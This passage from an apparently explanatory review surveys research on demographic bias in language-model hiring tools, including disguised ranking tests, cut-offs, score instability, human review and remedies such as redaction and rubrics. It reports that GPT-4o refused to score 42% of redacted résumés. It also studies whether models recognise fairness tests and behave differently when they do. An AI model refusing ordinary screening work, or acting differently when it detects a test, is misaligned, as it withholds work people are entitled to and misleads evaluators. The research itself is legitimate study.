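|---|---|---|
| Rating | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Disguised ranking | +0.03 places | −0.15 to +0.20 |

The rating gap is about half the size of Lukk's and in the same direction. It was positive in four of the five models, and the figure for lending was almost the same (+0.045). Gaebler and colleagues also found slightly higher ratings for minority applicants in real teaching applications. A small advantage in ratings therefore seems more likely than none, although it was not statistically significant after the correction here. The advantage may depend on the models' settings, because it nearly disappeared when the researchers reran two of the models with reasoning switched on.

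### What a null result can rule out

A test may find no gap because it is too weak to detect one. Researchers can check for this by adding a known disadvantage for one group to the data and seeing whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the triage rankings. They recovered an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. They estimated added gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but the intervals for both estimates included zero. The check therefore shows that the analysis can find a large gap, but not that it would find one as small as those in dispute.

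An **equivalence test** gives stronger evidence. Researchers choose a margin, the size of difference they want to rule out, and calculate a 90% interval for the actual difference. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, they can rule out a difference that large. Young and Matthews used this method to show that their models' pain ratings for different groups differed by less than one point on a 0-to-10 scale.

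Vohra and Ravikiran set the margin for rankings at 0.067 places, the largest racial gap that Lukk had found. Their original 150 disguised hiring lists gave too wide an interval, so they added 600 more. The combined estimate was 0.008 places with a standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, of 0.027. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way, so its far end is:

0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 = 0.052 places

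That is inside the margin, so the result rules out a hiring gap as large as 0.067 places in either direction. The researchers disclose that they decided to add lists after seeing their first result.

They added no lists for lending or triage, where the standard errors were 0.047 and 0.083. Even if the estimated gaps had been zero, the intervals would have reached 0.077 and 0.137 places, beyond the margin. A ranking penalty as large as Lukk's therefore remains possible in both domains.

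The hiring result also covers only Black and White applicants, though Vohra and Ravikiran describe it as bounding any ranking penalty in hiring. Lukk's experiment found a clear penalty for Asian claimants but none for Black claimants.

The two experiments also used different kinds of disguised list. Lukk's requests were meant to be roughly interchangeable, so a name could easily affect the order. Vohra and Ravikiran's applications differed in quality, which probably determined most of the ranking. Vohra and Ravikiran suggest another explanation, that some of the original reversal came from forcing models to rank equal requests. This seems less likely, because models hardly ever tied disguised lists in either experiment. Lukk's instructions didn't allow ties, and the models tied 0.06% of the disguised lists that varied race. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, but their models tied none of the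 disguised lists. Ranking applicants of nearly equal quality would better test whether names matter in close decisions.

### How a forced choice magnifies a preference

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, found that gender bias varied with the test format, even with the same CVs. In each trial, a model read a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and chose the better candidate. It then chose again with the names swapped. Across 22 models and 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. When they scored the CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women's average advantage was negligible.

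These results are compatible. A model that considered only the content would choose the same CV after the names were swapped, and so would choose the woman half the time. The rate would rise to 56.9% if the model chose whichever CV had the woman's name in about 14 of every 100 pairs and judged the rest on content. When two CVs are almost equally good, a preference too weak to change a whole-number score can still determine which one the model chooses.

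A forced choice also affects the selection-rate ratio. Every win for one applicant is a loss for the other, so the ratio falls below 0.80 if one group wins less than 44.4% of the time. In Rozado's experiment, men won 43.1% of the time, a ratio of 0.76. That would fail the four-fifths rule, even though the same models gave men's and women's CVs nearly the same scores.

Chen and Xiao had nine models make 41,717 comparisons between pairs of the Australian résumés, changing only whether the instructions forbade, allowed or encouraged ties. When ties were forbidden, the models mostly chose the résumé listed first, and the selection rate for non-Anglo versions was 0.39 times that for Anglo versions. This apparent disadvantage disappeared when ties were possible, and seven of the nine models then declared a tie at least 94% of the time.

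The models also tended to choose the more complete résumé. When only one version included the passage on activities and interests, they chose that version 64.8% of the time if the passage was neutral, and between 58.8% and 63.4% of the time if it suggested one of the five backgrounds. A researcher who looked only at one background might have mistaken this for a preference for that group.

Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious and attribute it to the test format. Position alone is unlikely to explain it, because a preference for whichever version comes first cancels out if each pair appears in both orders, as in their comparisons with the shorter résumé. The models may also have had a weak preference for the Anglo versions that they would otherwise have reported as a tie.

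Whether a weak preference matters depends on how an employer uses the model. If the software scores each applicant separately, a forced-choice test exaggerates the likely effect. If the software must choose between two applicants for the last place on a shortlist, it can't return a tie, so a weak preference will decide who gets the interview.

Pass-or-fail decisions can miss small differences between applicants. Roy and colleagues gave four models the same résumés in six formats and found that numerical scores generally distinguished better-qualified applicants more clearly than pass-or-fail decisions did. A pass-or-fail test could miss a small penalty for a cultural marker in the same way.

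### The order of the applicants

In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, being listed first raised an applicant's rank by an average of 0.11 places, or one place in about nine lists. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic gap. The estimates are too uncertain to show that position mattered more than race or gender, but the effect of position was large enough to distort a test that listed one group first more often than others.

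Forced choices show a similar effect. When being chosen was desirable, the models in Rozado's Manhattan Institute report chose the first person listed 57.2% of the time, slightly more often than they chose the woman. The effect was weak or absent when being chosen meant losing something. *Fragile preferences* found that models favoured the first candidate when the options were strong and later ones when they were weak. With three options, they favoured the middle one. So an employer can't correct for position by subtracting a fixed bonus from whoever comes first.

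A preference for a position could produce a difference between groups if the employer's software always lists applicants in the same order, although the preference is not discrimination in itself. Alphabetical order would repeatedly put people whose surnames start with A or B near the top, and the most common initials differ between ethnic groups.

Differences in application quality can also create a false gap, as Vohra and Ravikiran found in their own data. In the part of their experiment that reworded the rating instructions, they had paired Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for those with White names. With the new wording, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White ones. When they compared the same applications under both names, the effect of the new wording was only −0.01 points.

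### Comparing several groups at once

A tester who compares six groups might report the gap between the highest and lowest scores. This **spread** tends to be larger than the difference between two scores even if the names have no effect, because six random results have more chances to include an unusually high or low one. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, calculate how much larger. If repeated scores for the same application follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then on average:

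spread of six scores = 2.534σ

difference between two scores = 1.128σ

ratio = 2.534 / 1.128 = 2.25

Suppose a tester measures noise by scoring the same résumé twice and finds an average difference of 2 points. Even without bias, the spread across six names should then average 4.5 points. Morla and colleagues overlooked this in an earlier draft, where they treated a spread of about 2.4 times the noise as a substantial disparity.

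The remedy is to compare the spread across six groups with the spread across six repeated runs. Of the 40 combinations of model, domain and prompt that the researchers measured, 32 were above the noise level in the faulty comparison but only 10 were in the corrected one. In most of those 10, the model's answers varied so little between runs that the ratio was unreliable.

Even in the corrected spread, larger random differences can hide a small, consistent bias, such as one group scoring a single point lower on every résumé. Morla and colleagues therefore also shuffled the group labels 10,000 times within each set of otherwise identical applications and checked whether the real group averages were further apart than the shuffled ones. After correction for multiple tests, four of 34 combinations showed a significant difference, all in hiring.

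In all four, applications with names suggesting White men had the lowest average score, between 1.44 and 2.67 points below the highest-scoring group on a 100-point scale. In one, Claude Sonnet advanced 50.0% of the applications with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a selection-rate ratio of 0.77. Asking models to reason first, or to simulate a discussion between two reviewers, did not consistently widen the gaps.

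The direction of this result fits the small rating advantage for Black applicants in Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment, but that experiment doesn't independently confirm it because its applications came from the same benchmark. The shuffling test also shows only that the groups differ, not which is worst off. Two other hiring results narrowly missed statistical significance, and Black men came lowest in one of them.

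### Models that recognise a fairness test

A model that recognises a bias test may answer more carefully than it would in ordinary use. To test whether models recognised one, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asked what the request was for. They asked once with five possible answers to choose from, including a test of fairness, and once with none. The table compares the models' answers with how often they tied all four applicants.

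| Kind of list | Chose "fairness test" from five options | Described it as a fairness or bias test unprompted | Tied all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Irrelevant detail | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Disguised | 70% | 2% | 0% |
| Placebo | 74% | 5% | 0% |

The multiple-choice question overstates how often models recognize a fairness test, since they called 74% of the placebo lists fairness tests even though all the names in them came from one group. The models' unprompted answers suggest that they didn't recognize the disguised tests.

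If a list makes the purpose of the test obvious, finding no bias is therefore almost no evidence that a model is unbiased. The models scored every item as a tie, but a biased model would do the same if its bias doesn't show when the test is obvious.

Lukk offers three explanations for equal treatment in transparent lists. Models may detect the test, may have learned to respond cautiously to prompts that resemble bias tests in their training data, or may correctly find no reason to prefer one of several identical requests. Lukk argues that equal treatment is specific to race and gender, because models rarely split the money equally when the requests gave different causes of need. But unlike a name, the cause of someone's need can be a reason to give them more money.

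The lists with different hobbies or neighbourhoods are a better comparison, and the models also tied the applications in every one of those lists. This favours the third explanation, that models treat identical applications equally whichever irrelevant detail changes, but doesn't settle the question because the models also took these lists for fairness tests.

Models may be less likely to recognize a fairness test when it shows them one application at a time. In Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment, no model described a single application as a fairness test without prompting. When the models were given the multiple-choice question, however, the share of answers identifying it as one ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the unprompted answers are the better guide, recognition probably doesn't explain the small gaps that Gao and colleagues found when they showed models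 one profile at a time.

### Beyond names and short prompts

Vohra and Ravikiran's null results apply to names in short prompts, with models giving only numbers in response. The tests used only 12 base applications in each domain, and most of the models had reasoning switched off. A model that shows no name bias under these conditions may still give lower scores to answers written in a dialect, especially when it reads two versions side by side, or show a bias when the prompt includes details about the company. Hobbies and volunteering may also affect its scores, since the models in Chen and Xiao's study could often infer an applicant's background from them.

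Keita and colleagues found a consistent gender gap in salary estimates when résumés signalled gender in several ways. They added names, titles, pronouns and descriptive phrases to 2,484 résumés, calling men "decisive", for example, and women "empathetic". Five models estimated a suitable salary in two roles, ordinary recruiter and senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men, or $490 to $1,410 a year on a $50,000 salary.

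The result again depended on what the researchers asked the models to do. When the same models recommended jobs, they suggested managerial roles only slightly more often for the men's versions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used the same descriptive phrases in both versions. The man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so the gap may differ in newer models.

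The descriptive phrases had a more consistent effect. Wording typical of men raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, so a test that changed only the name would have missed part of the gap. None of the experiments described here includes a disguised ranking of applicants' answers that differ in dialect or cultural markers. Such a ranking would show whether these effects persist when a model has no obvious sign that it is being tested.

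## How scores become decisions

A score affects an applicant only through the decision that follows it. An employer may apply a cut-off, send a second model a written summary of the application, or show a recommendation to a recruiter. Any of these steps can change how much a small difference in scores matters.

### How a cut-off magnifies a small gap

Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves of the same width, and group B's average is 0.2 standard deviations below group A's. If the standard deviation is 5 points on a 100-point scale, the gap is one point. A cut-off at group A's average lets through half of group A and 42% of group B. Raising the cut-off changes the selection-rate ratio, although the scores stay the same:

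| Share of group A selected | Share of group B selected | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.58% | 0.58 |

The ratio drops below the four-fifths threshold once the employer selects fewer than about 35% of group A. But the gap in percentage points shrinks as the cut-off gets stricter, from 8 points in the first row to 0.4 in the last, so a report that gave only percentage points would make the strictest cut-off look the fairest.

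Employers that score applications by machine tend to have the most applicants, so they are also the most likely to use a strict cut-off. The same calculation applies when a model slightly favours women or Black applicants, as many recent models do.

### Coarse scores and unstable scores

The calculation assumes smooth, repeatable scores, which language models often don't produce. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026), a reliability audit posted in July 2026, had nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rate answers to ten common interview questions. The models played interviewers at Google, Meta or Amazon who were hiring software engineers, and rated each answer 10 to 50 times. They gave 4,600 ratings in total on a five-point scale:

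| Rating | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| No Hire | 0% |
| Leaning No Hire | 14.0% |
| Leaning Hire | 77.2% |
| Hire | 8.4% |
| Strong Hire | 0.4% |

The audit summarises this as an effective number of categories, where p is the share of ratings in each category:

effective categories = exp(−sum of p × ln p) = exp(0.707) = 2.03

Equal use of all five ratings would give 5, so the models used the scale about as fully as an evenly used two-point one.

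The choice of answers may explain much of this. The audit used one answer per question, all from a popular collection of interview advice, and had no human ratings for comparison. A good interviewer might put ten decent answers in the same category too. The audit would have needed some terrible answers and some excellent ones to show that models can't use the whole scale.

Suppose real applicants received ratings in these proportions, and an employer wanted to interview 20 out of 100. About 9 would be rated "Hire" or better, and the employer would have to pick the other 11 from 77 people with the same rating. It would therefore choose most of the shortlist using something other than the model's ratings, such as who applied first.

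Repeated ratings of the same answer also varied, though 62% of the combinations of model, question, company and seniority level got the same rating every time. The audit measures repeatability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from lasting differences between answers rather than from changes between runs. It ranged from 0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.85 for GPT-5.4-pro. (The text says that only one model exceeded 0.75 and four fell below 0.50, but the table of results shows three and two.)

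A low correlation can have two causes. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its rating between runs. GPT-5.4-mini was much steadier, but its correlation was still only 0.34 because it gave nearly every answer the same rating, leaving few consistent differences between answers to measure. Both problems make a score less useful for choosing between applicants, but running the model again would reveal only the first.

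Suppose an employer scores the same applicants twice and selects the top tenth each time. If the scores follow a bell curve and the two runs correlate at 0.85, about 62% of the people on the first shortlist will also be on the second. At a correlation of 0.16, about 16% will, compared with 10% in a lottery. Real applicants probably differ more than the audit's ten answers, which would make the results more repeatable than these figures suggest.

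Switching models can change the result as much as running the same model again. GPT-5.4-pro always rated the answers about tough feedback and conflict "Leaning No Hire", while GPT-5.4-mini always rated them "Leaning Hire". According to the audit, models from the same company can disagree more than models from different companies, but its published examples support this only for OpenAI. The correlation between rankings was 0.31 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro, compared with 0.94 for two Gemini models and 0.89 for two Claude models.

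### Can a model pick the stronger candidate?

A model that gives every applicant a 3 is consistent, but its scores don't distinguish stronger applicants from weaker ones. Testing accuracy requires applicants whose correct ranking is known, which real hiring data rarely provide. Castleman, Shen and colleagues, in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), created résumés with a known ranking from 186 job advertisements. For each job, a language model wrote a résumé that met every stated requirement. It then made a weaker version by removing one, two or three of the required qualifications, and a stronger version by adding the same number of qualifications listed as desirable.

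Nine models compared the résumés in pairs and could decline to choose. The table shows how often five of them picked the better-qualified candidate. The ranges cover résumés written by Claude and by Gemini.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% |
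| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

Most errors were refusals to choose. The typical model chose the weaker candidate in only 7% of its errors, though Llama 3.1 8B did so in 65%. Refusals do less harm if a person then compares the two résumés carefully. If the employer breaks the tie at random, half of the refusals become wrong decisions. For GPT-5 and candidates one qualification apart, random tie-breaking would put the weaker candidate ahead in roughly 7 of every 100 pairs.

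The same models would probably do worse in real hiring. One résumé in each pair had everything the other had and more, whereas real applicants usually have different strengths. When the researchers started from anonymised real résumés posted on Reddit, accuracy fell by an average of 9 percentage points. However, newer and larger models were generally more accurate than older and smaller ones, and the newest models tested date from 2025.

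Castleman and colleagues also compared equally qualified candidates whose résumés signalled different races and genders. When awards or memberships stated race and gender explicitly, models chose White men over an equal candidate in 14% of cases, and members of the other groups in 24% on average. When one candidate was better qualified, the models' errors favoured each group about equally often. As in the forced-choice tests, a weak preference seems to matter most when candidates are nearly equal, as many are just above and below a strict cut-off.

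An accurate model can still be influenced by presentation. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) varied how résumés presented the same competence. The best language models identified suitable candidates better than two simple keyword-matching programs did, but the language models changed their decisions much more often than the programs, which changed theirs in 4% and 5% of cases.

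### When a model reads another model's summary

Some hiring systems have one model summarise an application and another model, or a recruiter, judge the summary. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an applicant's name changes the summary. The researchers built 1,073 artificial résumés from US government descriptions of jobs, matched them with real vacancies, and gave each résumé eight names that suggested a man or a woman who was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Four older models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-32B) wrote 982,656 summaries.

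Each summary had three sentences of facts and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job. The facts, length and overall tone stayed largely the same whatever the name, but the fourth sentence varied more. For one applicant to a chief executive post, Llama wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and of "staff management" and "fiscal accountability" under a Black man's. The second wording describes someone who has been in charge of the work, rather than someone who could do it.

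Repeated runs with the same name also produced different wording, so the researchers compared that variation with the variation from changing the name. They set the threshold for a large shift at the level that only 5% of same-name pairs exceeded. For Gemma, changing the name made shifts above this threshold almost twice as frequent in the most affected pairs of groups. For GPT-4o-mini, the increase was at most 6%, so changing the name added almost nothing to the ordinary variation between runs.

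Gemma and GPT-4o-mini then acted as recruiters and scored each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. They read the original résumé, the whole summary, or only its fourth sentence. With a cut-off of 6, the researchers counted how often two of an applicant's eight versions got different decisions. If k versions pass, the share of pairs that disagree is:

k × (8 − k) / 28

If three of the eight pass, for example, 15 of the 28 possible pairs disagree, or 54%. These are the averages for summaries written by Gemma:

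| What the second model read | Pairs that disagree, GPT-4o-mini scoring | Pairs that disagree, Gemma scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Decisions were clearly less stable when the second model read only the evaluative sentence. But few systems would withhold the facts from that model, and giving it the whole summary increased disagreement when Gemma did the scoring and reduced it when GPT-4o-mini did. The effect of evaluative wording still persisted in the most extreme cases. Among the tenth of applicants whose fourth sentences varied most in how much they presented the applicant as taking charge, 15.2% had scores at least two points apart when the second model read the whole summary, compared with 7.2% when it read the résumé.

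### Consistent disadvantage and instability without a direction

When the second model read the résumés directly, its scores showed a small but consistent difference between groups, with Black and Hispanic women tending to score highest and White men lowest. This pattern almost disappeared when the model read only the fourth sentence. An applicant's score could rise or fall depending on the name, but no group gained or lost overall.

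Comparing selection rates between groups can reveal mistakes that fall on one group, but it misses mistakes that cancel out within each group. Suppose a model wrongly rejects ten people from group B and makes no other mistakes. The comparison will show the gap. Now suppose another model wrongly rejects ten people from each group and wrongly passes ten others from each. It makes 40 mistakes instead of 10, but the selection rates are the same as if it had made none.

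Instability can even hide a consistent disadvantage. If we add so much random variation to the scores in the earlier example that only 16% of the total variance is repeatable, the gap of 0.2 standard deviations shrinks to 0.08 of the new, wider standard deviation. A cut-off that selects 10% of group A now selects 8.7% of group B, and the ratio between the two rates rises from 0.69 to 0.87. The scorer now passes the four-fifths rule because its scores are more random.

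Nghiem and colleagues argue that this instability is still a form of bias, since changing only the name can change the decision. Their evidence is weaker than the rates of disagreement suggest, because they did not subtract the disagreement between runs with the same name. Only disagreement above that level is evidence that names matter. They also found that 72% to 88% of the cases with a large shift between names had a large shift between same-name runs too. This random variation is unfair for a different reason, because an applicant can lose an interview by chance while the employer believes the decision was based on merit.

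### When a person makes the final choice

Many employers rely on a recruiter to catch such mistakes. The University of Washington cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that used AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. To test how well such review works, Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the university had 528 people in the United States choose three of five men to interview for a job (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025). Two of the men were White, and another two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. These four were equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers excluded any round in which a participant chose him.

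The participants had four minutes per job and usually saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system, but that the researchers had set. Since each participant had to choose three of the four qualified men, every choice included both members of one group and only one of the other. The table shows how often the choice favoured the White candidates for well-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | Recommendations favouring White candidates | Participants' choices favouring White candidates |
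|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Always favour White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Always favour the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants treated the groups equally without biased advice, but reproduced the bias almost exactly when the advice was moderately biased. If 75% of choices favour the White candidates, each White candidate has an 87.5% chance of an interview and each of the others has a 62.5% chance, a selection-rate ratio of 0.71. In some conditions, even participants who thought the recommendations were poor tended to follow them.

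The experiment probably overstates how readily a recruiter would follow bad advice. The participants were paid volunteers from Prolific, and the four candidates were equally good, so following the advice never meant picking a worse one. A recruiter who sees a strong applicant marked down has a reason to object. The moderate bias was also large, since it copied the preferences of the embedding models Wilson and Caliskan tested in 2024. The results are still good evidence that human review does little to correct bias between similar candidates, where a reviewer has nothing obvious to notice.

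The university also reports that bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link groups with ideas such as high status. This is weak evidence for using such tests, because none of the direct comparisons in Wilson and colleagues' paper was statistically significant.

### What pooled audits miss

The best evidence on how one supplier's scores affect applicants across many employers comes from pymetrics, which scores applicants on online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. It does not use a language model or read anything applicants write. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from other players, and it recommends applicants who score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

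In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

A pooled figure like this can hide large gaps, as Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains with the example of warehouse and finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White applicants apply for each:

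| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black–White ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 | 50 | 1.40 |
| Finance | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Both | 110 | 110 | 1.00 |

The pooled ratio is perfect, but a Black applicant for the finance job is a third less likely to get through.

The researchers therefore separately checked each position for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact, the US term for a disparity that can prompt an investigation, if it failed the four-fifths rule for a group and the gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. By this standard, 10.6% of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 14.7%.

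Chance is unlikely to explain these results, because the same procedure flagged only 0.5% of positions for White applicants and 0.8% for Hispanic applicants. If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most successful group in each flagged position, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward. The disparities don't establish illegal discrimination, since the researchers had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the jobs. About 60% of applicants didn't give their race, so the true figures could differ.

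Pooling can hide gaps in the same way when the scorer is a language model, especially if its bias varies by job. Guidance on New York City's audit law appears to let a supplier combine the results of all its clients. The supplier could then report a good ratio even if some of those clients reject one group far more often than another.

Bommasani and colleagues also found that 10% of applicants who applied for four positions were recommended for none of them. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if the decisions had been independent, roughly 3% (0.418⁴) would have been rejected from all four. The researchers attribute the excess to employers' reliance on one supplier, and note that rejections in Kline and colleagues' field experiment were close to independent.

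That comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious résumés to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so a weak applicant might fail at several employers even if each used a different test. But pymetrics also reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad performance can count against someone in every application that uses pymetrics during that time.

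## Ways to reduce the bias

An employer can change an application before a model scores it, change how the model scores it, change the model itself, or check the scores afterwards. Most evidence on these remedies comes from experiments with adapted or artificial applications, and a remedy that works in a short test prompt may fail in real use.

### Redacting names and dropping sections

Redaction software finds names and other identifiers in an application and replaces them with placeholders. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested it on 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format. Five models scored each résumé from 1 to 10 under 12 men's and 12 women's names, and the versions with women's names averaged 0.162 points higher. The researchers then ran OpenAI's Privacy Filter on the résumés, and it found every name. In the four models they could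 analyse, the advantage for women's names fell from 0.139 points to 0.004.

The versions differed only in the name, so redacting it made them identical and necessarily removed the gap. Identical prompts still got different scores 17% of the time, even at temperature zero. Real applications contain other clues to an applicant's group. When Gaebler and colleagues redacted their teaching applications, the selection-rate ratios between groups changed relatively little.

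The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused to evaluate 42% of the redacted résumés, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter. If an employer's software treated a refusal as a low score, those applicants could lose an interview because of the redaction.

Redaction can also change everyone's scores. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies. One Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name, while one Claude model scored a well-qualified candidate higher with a name. An employer should therefore redact every application or none and, if it redacts, set its cut-off using scores from redacted applications.

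Dropping the sections on languages and interests removes more clues. In Tan and colleagues' Singapore experiment, a model could no longer identify ethnicity after all four kinds of marker were removed, but removing all of them except languages made almost no difference. Dropping these sections mainly hurts applicants with little paid experience, whose clubs and volunteering may be their only evidence of responsibility. It could also widen racial gaps, since Campion and colleagues found that adding text about applicants' experience to test results narrowed those gaps.

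### When the job needs the marker

Whether a marker is safe to remove depends on how relevant it is to the job. Tan and colleagues left out job advertisements that asked for a language, but an employer with Punjabi-speaking customers can't leave out such jobs.

Suppose such an employer has 100 applicants, 20 of whom speak Punjabi, and wants a shortlist of ten. If the software deletes every mention of languages, and the Punjabi speakers are otherwise as strong as the other applicants, the shortlist will include only two of them on average.

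A better solution is to ask all applicants whether they speak the required language, test those who say yes, and redact mentions of languages everywhere else. The model can then score the story about the angry visitor without knowing that the applicant spoke Punjabi to him. People of Punjabi origin will still pass more often, so the employer needs to be sure the job requires the language.

Some markers combine useful and irrelevant information. "President of the mosque's youth group" is evidence of leadership, and "president of a youth group" keeps most of that evidence without revealing the applicant's religion. An employer can estimate how much useful information such a change removes by scoring past employees' applications with and without the change and comparing how well the two sets of scores predict job performance. If the change makes the predictions worse, the employer can find out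 what information is missing and ask every applicant for it directly.

### Rewriting answers in one style

A language model could rewrite every answer in plain, standard English before another model scores it. This might remove penalties for hedging or dialect, but it could also lose facts. No experiment described here measures how such rewriting changes score gaps in hiring.

The nearest evidence on how accurately models can rewrite applicants' answers comes from translation between dialects. *Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules* (2025) converted Greek dialect proverbs into standard Greek and had three native speakers judge the results on criteria that included preserving the meaning. They preferred the output of GPT-4o combined with rules about word forms about 90% of the time. This preference doesn't show that the method kept every detail, and an interview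 answer has many more details to lose than a proverb.

The rewriting model can also add signals of its own. Leininger and colleagues found that models chose different German words for men and women when they wrote résumés from identical profiles. An employer should therefore redact names before rewriting. The researchers suggest that applicants who use a model to write a résumé also leave their names out of the prompt.

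Asking a model for facts is safer than asking it for an assessment, because in the model-written summaries that Nghiem and colleagues studied, the evaluative sentence varied more with the applicant's name than the factual sentences did. The models did follow an instruction to leave out the applicant's identity. About 99.6% of the summaries omitted the first name, and none contained a surname or a gendered pronoun.

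Rewriting every answer with the scoring model would let every applicant benefit from that model's preference for its own prose. Rewriting only the answers that look informal would give those applicants an advantage, because Xu and colleagues found that models preferred summaries even when they had only polished them.

Another approach keeps the applicant's answer unchanged and asks for more detail. *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* (2026) proposes a system that asks follow-up questions from a fixed list and then estimates whether the person has a skill, so that a modest or informal first answer has less effect on the result. An applicant who wrote that the visitor "got his food" could then explain that she was the one who brought it.

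### Rubrics that credit evidence

A rubric can have the model check for particular facts instead of forming an overall impression. For the story about the angry visitor, the model might check whether the applicant explains why the person was upset, what she did about it, and how it ended.

The formal version from the earlier example ("found out he had waited forty minutes, and brought him a meal") answers the first two questions. The conversational version ("he'd been waiting ages, so he got his food and was fine after that") answers the first and last. Both score 2 out of 3, and a recruiter can see which fact each one lacks. One of Roy and colleagues' six formats is a rubric that assesses each qualification separately, and they note that more of the assessment can be checked with such formats. Stuart and colleagues' prototype also records what changed its estimate. In one case, it withdrew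 credit for a fraud-detection system after the applicant explained that the company had never put it into use.

A general rubric offers much less protection. Kharchenko and colleagues gave their models a five-point rubric and a sample answer for every question, and hedged answers still scored lower. In education, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, had two models mark answers from 1 to 10 using a rubric and explicit instructions not to penalise grammar, style or informal language. The researchers had rewritten each answer in three ways, meaning to keep the content the same. These are the average losses for the 20 essays:

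| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 points | 1.20 points |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 points | 0.90 points |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 points | 0.30 points |

The same changes had almost no effect on scores for programming answers and little effect on scores for mathematics answers. This supports using rubrics with checkable facts, although the models gave most mathematics answers nearly full marks, which left little room for differences. The experiment can't show how much the instructions helped, because every prompt included them.

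More detail does not always improve a rubric. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that short keyword prompts generally worked better than long rubrics when models scored several qualities separately. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) warns that a detailed rubric for open-ended interview questions could introduce new biases, because whoever writes the rubric has to decide in advance what a good answer contains. For instance, a rubric that expects an example from office work would disadvantage an applicant whose example comes from volunteering in a kitchen.

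An employer with a good rubric should keep the wording fixed. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that small changes in wording can alter a model's verdicts and that fixing the rubric makes scores more consistent. It also cites evidence that models favour text from their own model family even under objective criteria, marking up to 50% of wrong answers as satisfactory.

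### Telling the model to ignore identity

Instructing a model to ignore an applicant's identity is the easiest remedy to apply but one of the least reliable. Hoffstedde and colleagues told their models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, using only one wording, and the women's advantage fell only from 0.162 to 0.137 points. They conclude that the instruction had no meaningful effect. However, their 95% interval includes reductions of up to 0.068 points, about two-fifths of the original gap, so the instruction may have helped somewhat.

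Describing the model as fair doesn't solve the problem either. Keita and colleagues gave models the role of a "senior HR expert", described as trained in fairness and using standardised methods to assess salaries. The models still gave men higher salary estimates. Compared with the ordinary recruiter role, the expert role widened the gap in some models and narrowed it in others.

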